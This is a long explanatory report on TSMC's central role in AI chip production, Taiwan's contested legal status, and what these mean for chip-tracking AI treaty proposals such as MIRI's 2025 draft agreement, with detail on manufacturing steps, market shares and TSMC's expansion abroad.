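# TSMC, Taiwan's Legal Status and the Design of an International AI Treaty

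## TSMC, Taiwan and proposals for an AI treaty

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips that other companies design, including most of the advanced chips used for artificial intelligence (AI). Most of its factories are in Taiwan. The island governs itself, but the People's Republic of China claims it as its own territory, and few states recognise it as a country. Several proposals for an international AI treaty would work by counting and tracking these chips. They would therefore depend on factories in Taiwan, whose government could probably not sign the treaty.

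### The company and the island

Much of the chip industry separates design from manufacturing. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, owns no factories and sends its designs to TSMC. A foundry manufactures chips designed by other companies, and TSMC is the largest. In its factories, called fabs (short for fabrication plants), machines build circuits layer by layer on thin silicon discs called wafers. AI chips are processors built mainly to train or run AI models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

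The AI chip supply chain depends on a few companies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, writes in its *Summary* of a draft treaty that Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC fabricates them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

Taiwan, officially the Republic of China (ROC), has an elected president and legislature, and its own army, courts and currency. The People's Republic of China (PRC) has never governed the island, but it regards Taiwan as a province and reserves the right to take it by force. About a dozen states, mostly small countries in Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific, have formal diplomatic relations with the government in Taipei. The United States, Japan and every member of the European Union recognise the government in Beijing instead, and deal with Taiwan through unofficial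 offices.

Treaties bind their parties, the states that have legally joined them. China would have to be a party to any serious AI treaty because it is one of the two leading AI powers, and it objects to Taiwan joining anything as a state. So Taiwan would most likely not be a party, even though the fabs are in Taiwan.

### Why treaty drafters count chips

Chips are one of the few things a government can control if it wants to limit AI. Anyone can copy a training program in seconds and carry it across a border on a memory stick, and research ideas spread through conversation. Chips are physical objects with serial numbers, prices and locations. The most advanced models need thousands of them, in buildings whose electricity use is hard to hide. Because so few suppliers make AI chips, inspectors at a small number of fabs could in principle count the new ones made each year.

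In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) base most of their scheme for verifying a treaty on these properties. They acknowledge that monitoring new production misses chips that companies have already sold. Governments would have to find those as well, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

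The falling amount of computation needed for training is a harder problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, or 81 over four years. A model that took 10^24 arithmetic operations to train at the start of that period would take about 1.2 × 10^22 at the end, which sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform in little more than a week at full speed. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into better algorithms as well as hardware, though they concede that this is controversial and normally a bad idea. Such a restriction also looks much harder to verify than a count of chips. But without one, even perfect control of TSMC's output would provide less safety every year.

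### The MIRI draft agreement

The most fully drafted proposal of its kind is the one Scher and colleagues in MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025, which has fifteen articles, commentary and precedents from arms control. It is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely, which they think could take decades. They define superintelligence as AI superhuman enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft is useful even to readers who think that danger remote, because it specifies what a chip-based treaty would require of each party.

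The draft measures training in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Its rules depend on the total:

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |

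The treaty's officials could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Otherwise the ceiling is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models were already above the ceiling in mid-2025. They set it low to leave a margin for better algorithms, and they describe all their numbers as guesses that need more study. If algorithms have kept improving threefold each year, much of that margin is gone.

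How quickly a developer could reach these limits depends on how many chips it has. The draft measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100, or 989 trillion operations a second. Parties would have to declare every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 after two years of continuous use. Real clusters run well below full speed and would take longer. Anyone who wanted to break the ban in a reasonable time would need far more than sixteen chips, and the other rules are meant to make it difficult to assemble a large hidden stock.

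Each party would have 120 days to find its larger clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of their locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It would then update the register every 90 days. Anyone moving AI chips would need to give 14 days' notice and get approval from the international organisation that would run the inspections, which the draft calls the Coalition Technical Body. A broken chip would count as working until this body had certified its destruction. Nuclear inspectors call this combination of declarations, records and inspections safeguards. Here its main purpose would be to prevent diversion, the movement of chips out of the monitored supply to an undeclared user.

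This record-keeping would be of little use if chips could leave the factory uncounted. Under Article VI, as MIRI summarises it, facilities that produce AI chips, including TSMC's, would either operate under the treaty body's monitoring or shut down. The treaty body would also track and approve sales of the chips and the equipment used to make them.

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would sit above the treaty body. It would act only by consensus, and each member could veto the treaty body's decisions. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanied Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, set the same thresholds but distributed power very differently. It would have created an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference in which every party had one vote, and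 a council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. The council would have decided most questions by majority. The change matters for Taiwan because Beijing, which could have been outvoted in the earlier council, could block any new decision in the later one, presumably including a special arrangement with Taipei.

Article I makes the difficulty worse. It allows only parties to own or operate AI chips, or to have the capacity to manufacture them, where these could lead to superintelligence without supervision. Read literally, this would forbid Taiwan from running the fabs that supply everyone else, unless it could join. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest in their commentary that Taiwan could adhere to the agreement, accepting its rules without becoming a party, much as it already accepts nuclear inspections.

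### Where matters stand in late 2026

No treaty that limits AI training or tracks AI chips is in force, and there is no public sign that Washington and Beijing are negotiating one. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no limit on chips or computation.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. At the Washington summit they established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The fact sheet uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the term does not imply that the talks concern superintelligence in MIRI's sense. Before the Shenzhen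 meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue's aims, none of which involves counting chips: to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and warn each other of serious incidents, as reported in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

Afterwards Bessent told a television channel that the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks mentioned this, so his account is the only evidence of the agreement so far.

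Trump told reporters after the September summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In Shenzhen he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Xi's language is more accommodating. He told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state agency Xinhua, which Rediff cited in *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But such a general statement commits Beijing to very little.

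The Shenzhen meeting also showed how closely AI is tied to older disputes. The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disagreements over AI chips and American export controls remained unresolved. Xi also raised Taiwan, and according to Beijing, Trump reaffirmed that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence. The Russian state outlet Sputnik relayed Beijing's account in *APEC Summit* (2026), and it is better evidence of what Beijing wanted on the record than of Trump's exact words. Even so, a negotiation over TSMC's fabs would have to address the chip and Taiwan disputes together.

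Pressure for some kind of agreement has come from inside the AI companies. On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explained that the signatories wanted the means to carry out a slowdown if it became necessary, but were not asking for one now. They included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The software developer Simon Willison later gave the number of signatures as 1,324. To trust a slowdown, rivals would need some way to check that everyone had slowed down, and chip tracking is an obvious candidate.

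Britain has the clearest official initiative, though it is much milder than MIRI's proposal. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) set out plans on 30 November for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Its four principles are that humans can tell when AI goes wrong and step in, that developers disclose risks and report incidents, that independent experts can check their work, and that AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The government hopes for signatures at a summit in November 2027, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). American support looks doubtful, since Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

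Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in December that he saw little hope for now of the United States and China accepting a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. His essay, which appeared in Greek as Trager (2026), *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, instead proposes an international body that would set safety standards for states to write into their own laws. According to a summary by the Bulgarian outlet Actualno, *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, the body would certify countries that met its standards and encourage trade in AI technology only among them, without sending inspectors into companies. The model is the Financial Action Task Force, whose lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering lead banks to avoid those countries. TSMC's fabs would not be inspected under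 this plan, but Taiwan's status would still be an issue, because someone would have to decide whether to certify the place where most AI chips come from.

Events in 2026 seem to justify Trager's pessimism about a binding treaty. MIRI does not expect a sudden leap either. It imagines governments starting with joint commitments and communication channels, then giving advance notice of large training runs, and finally accepting limits that each side can verify. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on is an early step in that sequence. MIRI also notes that many policies gained political support only after a crisis. If that happened with AI, diplomats would have little time to decide how a treaty can bind factories whose government may be unable to join it, a question the existing drafts leave largely to commentary.

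## How an AI chip is made and which steps depend on TSMC

A dozen or more companies work on an AI chip before it reaches a data centre, and TSMC does only part of the work. One example is Nvidia's B300, which accounted for 63% of the AI chips Nvidia sold at the end of 2025, according to the *Methodology* for the research group Epoch AI's estimates of chip component supply. The B300 combines eight stacks of memory with two processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations.

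### From design to finished wafer

Nvidia's engineers describe the circuit in code, and specialised software turns the code into a layout of billions of transistors. Synopsys and Cadence, both Californian, and the German-owned Siemens EDA sell most of this software. Nvidia has to choose a manufacturer before it finishes the layout, because the layout must follow TSMC's rules on things like how narrow a wire may be, and it reuses blocks of circuitry that TSMC and its partners have already shown to work on the same process. Nvidia is the largest designer, with 65.5% of the AI computing power that the five leading designers sold in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google, which develops its TPUs with the chip company Broadcom, had about 22%.

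The finished design file goes to a mask shop. A mask is a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and an advanced chip needs dozens. TSMC makes most of its own masks, and its capital budget includes mask-making, according to *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The masks for the finest layers are mirrors, because glass absorbs the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light that prints those layers. Two Japanese companies, Hoya and AGC, supply nearly all the blank mirrors.

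Printing works roughly like film photography. A machine coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects the mask's pattern onto it. A developing fluid washes away part of the resist. Other machines then etch the areas the resist no longer covers, add new material and polish the surface flat, and the cycle repeats for the next layer. The whole process takes about three months. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for older machines, so it can print much finer features. ASML's machines produce it by firing a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second.

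Engineers call each generation of manufacturing technology a process node and name it in nanometres, although the names no longer match the size of any part of the chip. The B300 and the older H100 both use nodes in TSMC's 5 nm family. The H100's dies came from TSMC's Fab 18 in the southern city of Tainan, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. TSMC also makes Google's TPU v7, using a 3 nm process. Samsung and Intel are the only other companies with comparable nodes in volume production. TSMC has begun making advanced wafers in Arizona, but most still come from Taiwan.

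### Testing, packaging and assembly

Before the wafer is cut, fine needles touch the contacts on each die and a test machine checks the circuits. The machines come mainly from Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States, and Taiwanese contractors such as King Yuan Electronics do much of the testing. Testing now limits output too. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cited supply-chain reports that chips of the B300's generation take three to four times as long to test as the H100's, and that the next generation, Rubin, could take seven times as long. After testing, a saw cuts the wafer into dies.

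A lithography machine can print an area of at most 26 by 33 mm (858 mm²) in one exposure. The H100's die, at 814 mm², is close to that limit. To build a bigger processor, Nvidia has to join several dies, which is one reason packaging now matters so much.

Advanced packaging joins processor dies and memory into one unit. TSMC's main version for AI chips, chip on wafer on substrate (CoWoS), places them side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with far denser wiring than a circuit board, and then mounts the interposer on a larger base. The memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. The B300 has 288 gigabytes of it, compared with 80 in the H100. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM, while TSMC essentially controls CoWoS.

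CoWoS packaging also depends heavily on Taiwan. TSMC flies the wafers it makes in Arizona to Taiwan because all its packaging capacity is there, according to TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026). So for now, an Nvidia processor with an American-made die can still need packaging in Taiwan before it works.

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so the available figures come from analysts and the Taiwanese press. Epoch AI uses a range of 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month for the end of 2025 and 90,000 to 110,000 for the end of 2026. Tom's Hardware gives more than 106,000 for 2026, and TecnoAndroid gives 130,000 by the end of that year. Forecasts for later years differ more. Tom's Hardware reports a target of 227,000 in 2027, while TecnoAndroid expects 260,000 only at the end of 2028. A figure a little above 100,000 for late 2026 seems safe, but the later figures are plans, and plans for CoWoS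 have changed often.

The number of chips also grows more slowly than the number of CoWoS wafers, because the packages are getting larger. TSMC now mass-produces packages with 5.5 times the area of the largest printable die and expects to make some with 14 times the die's area in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* (2026). Judged by area alone, a 300 mm wafer has room for at most 15 packages of the present size or five of the larger size.

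The last step is assembly into servers. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron do most of this, in Taiwan, Mexico, the United States and elsewhere. They mount the packages on boards and fit the boards into racks with ordinary processors, networking and cooling. TSMC has no part in this work, which is much easier to move than a fab. Epoch AI assumes that about ten weeks pass between finishing a logic wafer and selling the finished chip. Adding the three months of wafer processing gives a total of a little over five months.

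### From one wafer to a year's output

A simple formula gives the number of whole dies that fit on a round wafer of diameter *d*, where *S* is the area of one die:

dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For an H100, with *d* = 300 mm and *S* = 814 mm², the result is 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 dies. Epoch AI leaves out a 3 mm rim that fabs cannot use, which would reduce the count to 60.

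The fraction of these dies that work is called the yield. Epoch AI puts it at 50 to 85% for advanced nodes, with large dies towards the bottom of the range. At an assumed yield of 67%, a wafer gives 42 good dies. At a packaging yield of 97%, those become 41 finished H100s. Epoch AI's median price for a 5 nm wafer is $17,500, so each good die costs Nvidia a little over $400, while customers pay tens of thousands of dollars for the finished product.

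Forty-one chips are enough to build two clusters above the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, so even a single wafer matters to a treaty of that kind.

TSMC does not report the world's yearly output of AI chips, so it has to be estimated from sales data. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. A TPU v7, for example, counts as about 2.3. This ignores differences in memory and networking, so it measures only theoretical performance. According to Voronoi, the five leading designers sold about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that quarterly sales have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that pace continued, sales in the four quarters of 2026 would be about 5.7, 7.1, 9.0 and 11.3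 million H100-equivalents, or about 33 million for the year.

Two other estimates agree with this. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Jason Li) found that total computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, and the same growth during 2026 would add 32 million. For Google alone, *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You) reported shipments of 2 million in the third quarter of 2026. That is 22% of the projected 9.0 million, almost exactly Google's share in late 2025. But Epoch AI published all of these estimates, so their agreement only checks the arithmetic. Its intervals typically span a factor of two, and the true figure for 2026 could reasonably be anywhere from 23 to 47 million.

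If all of those 33 million were H100s, TSMC would need about 800,000 wafers to make them. Epoch AI's median estimates imply that TSMC produced about 3.4 million wafers at 3 nm and 5 nm in 2025, so AI chips would take less than a quarter of them. A treaty's count would also have to be very accurate, because missing one chip in a thousand would leave out 33,000 H100-equivalents, enough for more than 1,900 clusters above the draft's threshold.

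### Why rivals have not caught up

Yield, the share of dies that work, matters more for AI chips than for almost anything else a foundry makes. The simplest model assumes that defects fall on the wafer at random, with an average of *D* per square centimetre, and that one defect ruins a die. The yield is then e^(−SD), where *S* is the die's area in square centimetres. The table applies this to a phone chip of 100 mm² and to the H100's die. The defect rates are illustrative because foundries keep the real ones confidential.

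| Defects per cm² | Yield of a phone chip | Yield of an H100 die | Good H100 dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% | 42 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 44% | 28 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% | 12 |

A foundry with four times as many defects as its rival gets about an eighth fewer working phone chips per wafer than its rival, which a discount could make up for, but more than two-thirds fewer working H100s. Designers reduce the effect by including spare parts. The H100's die has 144 processing blocks and Nvidia sells it with 132 switched on, so a die with a few faulty blocks is still usable. Real yields therefore fall less steeply than in the table, but a weak process still lowers the yield of a large die much more than that of a small one.

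Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first was not due until the third, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). These products, a laptop processor and a phone processor, show that TSMC's rivals can build 2 nm transistors. But they are weak evidence that either company could make millions of large AI dies for Nvidia, because both chips are far smaller than an AI die and each company designed its own. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, still describes better 2 nm yields as Samsung's main goal.

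Engineers raise yields by tracing thousands of small faults back to particular machines, chemicals and settings. A company that processes more wafers sees more faults and can pay for more engineers to trace them. In July, TSMC expected to spend $60–64 billion on new capacity and equipment in 2026, with 70–80% of it going to advanced nodes. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that a new node now takes five to seven years to develop, build and bring to full production. Money alone does not shorten this much, since Samsung has plenty and still trails TSMC.

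Customers cannot switch quickly either, because they would have to redo the chip's physical layout under another foundry's rules, make test chips, and wait for capacity. Wei, who has an interest in making switching sound hard, put the whole process at about five years. That is probably too long for a customer that already knows the other foundry. Nvidia had Samsung make its 2020 gaming GPUs and then returned to TSMC, but it planned those moves years ahead and could not have made them in response to a sudden crisis.

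Packaging gives customers another reason to stay with TSMC, which can take a design from blank wafer to finished package. Yield also matters here, because a failed package wastes the processor dies and all the memory attached to them. TSMC puts its yield for current large packages at over 98%. Packaging also seems to be where TSMC is closest to facing competition. Wei said in July that packaging capacity was so tight that it held back his customers' growth, and he welcomed Intel's rival technology, EMIB-T, because it would let TSMC sell more wafers. Taiwanese analysts cited by TecnoAndroid expect Intel to have capacity equivalent to 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. Other packaging companies, including Taiwan's ASE and the American firm Amkor, are already taking some of the work that TSMC can't fit in.

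### Three different market shares

The figures often quoted for TSMC's dominance, such as 70%, 90% and "nearly all", measure different things. The 70% figure is its share of foundry revenue, which covers chips of every kind, including cheap ones for cars and washing machines. The research firm TrendForce put that share at a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026), and Counterpoint Research put it at 73% a quarter earlier. *Foundry 2.0* (Galen Zeng, 2026) forecast only 44% for 2026, using a broader definition of a foundry that also counts companies such as Intel that make chips they design themselves.

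Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for advanced logic (processors made at 5 nm or below), with a range of 85 to 95%. The estimate is based on analysts' figures, and Epoch AI warns that some of them may include 7 nm. It covers 2024 and 2025, and no equally careful estimate exists for 2026. Most of this capacity is used for phone and computer chips. AI chips used only 10 to 12% of the world's advanced logic wafers in 2025, depending on which of Epoch AI's two calculations is used.

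TSMC's share of AI chips, the share that matters most to a treaty, is higher still. Huawei sold 132,000 of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents in Voronoi's ranking. The other four designers all use TSMC, so its share of the total is about 97%. The ranking leaves out smaller companies, many of them Chinese, so the true share is probably in the mid-nineties. Nothing published in 2026 suggests much change. In October, an analyst at the trading platform eToro said that every leading AI chip still goes through TSMC's factories (The Straits Times, *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter*, 2026).

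TSMC reports revenue from AI chips as part of high-performance computing, a category that also includes processors for ordinary computers and servers. The category made up 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 66% in the second, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. That is about $32 billion, which is an upper limit on what TSMC earned from AI chips that quarter.

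### TSMC's suppliers and the single-chokepoint claim

Nearly every AI chip passes through TSMC's factories, and writers on AI policy often call the company the AI industry's single chokepoint. That description is wrong if it means that only TSMC could stop production, because several of its suppliers could too.

TSMC, Samsung and Intel all buy their extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines from ASML, so ASML's position is even stronger than TSMC's. ASML in turn buys its mirrors from Zeiss in Germany and makes its light sources in San Diego. American companies dominate the equipment for other steps in the fab: Applied Materials for depositing thin films, Lam Research for etching and KLA for inspection. The US government has used this dependence on American technology to impose its export rules on factories abroad.

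TSMC told investors in July that it foresaw no equipment bottleneck. By then its expected needs had reached 1.9 times its original estimate. In October, Tom's Hardware reported that delivery times for tools had risen to as much as eight months, from three to six months before. TSMC, which usually bargains hard, was reportedly ordering at existing prices.

Japanese companies supply most of the world's photoresist, and Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that apply it in EUV production. Shin-Etsu and Sumco are the two largest makers of blank wafers. Ajinomoto produces almost all the insulating film in the base of an AI chip's package. In early 2019, a bad batch of photoresist spoiled tens of thousands of wafers at one of TSMC's fabs and cost the company about $550 million in revenue that quarter.

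HBM is the largest expense. Epoch AI estimates that the four big American designers spent $52.1 billion on components for AI chips in 2025. Of this, $31.5 billion (60%) went to HBM and $15.3 billion (29%) to logic wafers and CoWoS, the parts that TSMC sells. Wei joked in July that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, when TSMC's was below 68%. Memory makers have bargaining power because HBM is scarce. The four designers used about two-thirds of the world's HBM in 2024 and 97% of it in the last quarter of 2025. But the memory maker SK Hynix also depends on TSMC, which makes the bottom layer of its newest HBM stacks.

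The step that limits AI chip production changes from year to year, so a current shortage is a poor guide to which steps give lasting power. CoWoS capacity was almost fully used at the end of 2024. That shortage eased during 2025 as TSMC expanded capacity, and HBM then became the tighter limit. In 2026 wafers have run short as well, with nearly every major AI chip family moving to TSMC's 3 nm node at the same time. The Decoder reported that SemiAnalysis expected TSMC's 3 nm lines to run beyond their nominal capacity in the second half of the year. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI accounts for just under 60% of 3 nm output in 2026 and could reach 86% in 2027.

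Suppliers differ in how fast they could stop TSMC's production. Without new machines from ASML, TSMC could not expand, but its existing fabs would keep running until they needed parts or service that only ASML provides. A fab cut off from Japanese photoresist would stop much sooner, because photoresist keeps for only months. Without HBM, TSMC could still make processor dies but could not finish the AI chips. To count chips, a treaty needs a supplier that knows what it is making. TSMC knows the customer and the design for each wafer, and how many packages leave its CoWoS lines. ASML does not know whether a machine will print phone chips or AI chips, and a photoresist company knows even less. The HBM makers come closest to TSMC, since AI chips now take almost all their HBM, but three companies would have to report and none of them sees the finished chip.

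TSMC is therefore hard to replace as a place to count chips, but it depends on other companies that could cut off its supplies. These companies are mainly in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and the United States. Unlike Taiwan, all four countries could sign a treaty as states, and they could allow supplies to TSMC only if it accepts inspections.

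## How much production could move away from Taiwan

Taiwan will probably still make most of the world's advanced chips in 2030. TSMC is building abroad faster than ever, but it is building even more in Taiwan. Wei told analysts in October that over the next few years the company would build 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan and five or six abroad, according to Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026). About 70% of the new plants would therefore be in Taiwan.

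Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), citing Taiwan's Commercial Times, reported that factories outside Taiwan could hold about 20% of TSMC's total capacity by 2028, and that TSMC expects to have about 30% of its capacity at 2 nm and below in the United States by 2030. These are second-hand accounts of plans, and the first figure covers chips of every kind. But even if TSMC meets both, most of the newest capacity would still be in Taiwan if a treaty began in 2030.

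### TSMC's factories abroad

Arizona is the only place outside Taiwan where TSMC makes advanced chips. Its first fab there has produced in volume since late 2024, using N4, a process in the 5 nm family. TSMC does not publish the fab's output, but Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026) reports rough figures that two customers gave at a ceremony in Phoenix on 4 December. Apple's Tim Cook said he expected more than 100 million Arizona-made chips for Apple products in 2026, and Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD said AMD had shipped millions of server processors from Arizona.

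If an average Apple chip measures 100 mm² and 90% of the chips work, a wafer yields about 580 good chips. By Cook's figure, Apple would then need roughly 170,000 wafers a year, about 5% of the 3.4 million advanced wafers that Epoch AI's estimates imply for TSMC in 2025. TSMC wants Arizona to become what it calls a gigafab, which it expects to make 100,000 wafers a month. Apple needs only about 14,000 a month, though other customers add to the total.

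The second Arizona fab is due to start volume production at 3 nm in the third quarter of 2027, almost five years after TSMC began making 3 nm chips in Taiwan. The delay may shrink for later fabs. Hartware reports that TSMC now needs four to five quarters to set up a factory abroad, down from about six before and up to three years for the first one in Arizona.

The sites in Japan and Germany matter much less for AI at present, because the first fab in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, and the fab in Dresden use processes of 12 nm or older. The Kumamoto fab has been in mass production since the end of 2024, according to ANI's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027*. Its design capacity is about 55,000 wafers a month, and Dresden should eventually process 40,000. TSMC has since chosen 3 nm for its second Kumamoto fab, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看* (2026), so Japan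 could become a source of AI chips in 2028.

| Location | Production in late 2026 | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 4 nm | 3 nm in the third quarter of 2027; 2 nm by the end of the decade |
| Kumamoto, Japan | Older nodes, including image sensors | 3 nm at a second fab in 2028 |
| Dresden, Germany | Fab under construction | Older nodes for cars and industry |
| Taiwan | All nodes down to 2 nm | Two more 3 nm fabs in 2027 and 2028; 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027 |

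Much of Arizona's output still goes to Taiwan for packaging, according to a Korean report by 정, *TSMC “美애리조나에 패키징 공장…2029년 이전 구축”*. TSMC has started work on a packaging plant in Arizona and wants to offer CoWoS packaging there before 2029. Amkor aims to open its own plant in the state in early 2028. Until then, inspectors would often have to track a processor to Taiwan and back to follow it from wafer to finished chip.

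### The January 2026 trade deal

The US government wants production to move much faster. In January 2026 the American Institute in Taiwan and its Taiwanese counterpart, which serve as unofficial embassies, signed a trade deal. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment*, Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in American production of chips, energy and AI, and Taiwan is to guarantee at least $250 billion of credit for further investment. In return, the United States limits its general tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15%. A companion agreement in February added commitments on export controls.

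The terms most likely to influence where TSMC builds concern Section 232 duties, which the president can impose on imports for reasons of national security. While a Taiwanese company is building a fab in the United States, it may import up to 2.5 times the planned capacity free of these duties. Once the fab is complete, the limit falls to 1.5 times. A company building a fab for 20,000 wafers a month could import 50,000 wafers a month duty-free during construction and 30,000 afterwards. If it imported all 30,000, it would be making 40% of its duty-free American supply in the United States.

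Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has applied the same percentage to Taiwan's whole chip industry. He said he wanted 40% of it, including suppliers, to move to the United States, and that companies that did not build there would probably face a 100% tariff, as Hunnicutt reported in *U.S. and Taiwan reach trade deal*. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) describes the goal as meeting 40% of American demand for advanced chips from domestic factories by the end of Trump's term. The quotas fit that version better, but it still looks out of reach by January 2029, when TSMC will probably have only two Arizona fabs in volume production.

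The financial terms are also more modest than they sound. Lutnick's $250 billion of investment includes $100 billion that TSMC had already promised in 2025. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun, Taiwan's chief negotiator, estimated that the guarantees would need $6.25–10 billion of actual funding over five phases, the Taipei Times reported. The first phase provides $800 million, which companies have had to apply for since it opened in July, according to UDN's *半導體赴美投資享2.5倍豁免 經部力爭晶片鏈豁免美關稅*. Officials say they will not rush into a second phase.

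By late November, Washington had also not announced the wider chip tariffs that were its main threat. In January it had put a 25% duty on certain AI chips, with broad exemptions. Cheng expects Taiwanese companies to pay nothing within their quotas and at most 15% above them, whatever the general rate, according to UDN's *談美232關稅 鄭麗君：非半導體優惠已落實 半導體預先取得配額內免稅*. If that holds, a company that declined to expand in America would lose its quota, but one that had already started expanding would have little reason to hurry.

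TSMC's American programme has grown anyway, mainly because its largest customers are there. The company announced a $12 billion plant in 2020, and its total commitment reached $165 billion in March 2025. In July 2026 it added $100 billion for four more plants, bringing the total to $265 billion, according to NIST (2026), the US standards agency. The Arizona plan now consists of ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. Trump repeatedly gave the figure as $365 billion when he broke ground on the fifth phase in December. AP reported in *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona* that TSMC confirmed the lower number and has no timeline for reaching it. Wei had told analysts in July that the pace would depend on the market and customer demand.

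### What Taipei wants to keep

Taipei describes all this as growth and denies that its industry is leaving. "This is not supply-chain relocation", Cheng said after the deal, and in February she called a 40% shift of capacity "impossible", according to the Cyprus Mail's *Taiwan tells US it is 'impossible' to move 40 per cent* (2026). She mainly argues that Taiwan built its network of suppliers and skills over decades and cannot move it abroad. The Stimson Center counts more than 300 companies in that network, from designers to testing firms. Cheng has an obvious interest in saying this, since many Taiwanese see the industry as a "silicon shield" against attack, but Arizona's continued dependence on Taiwanese packaging supports her argument.

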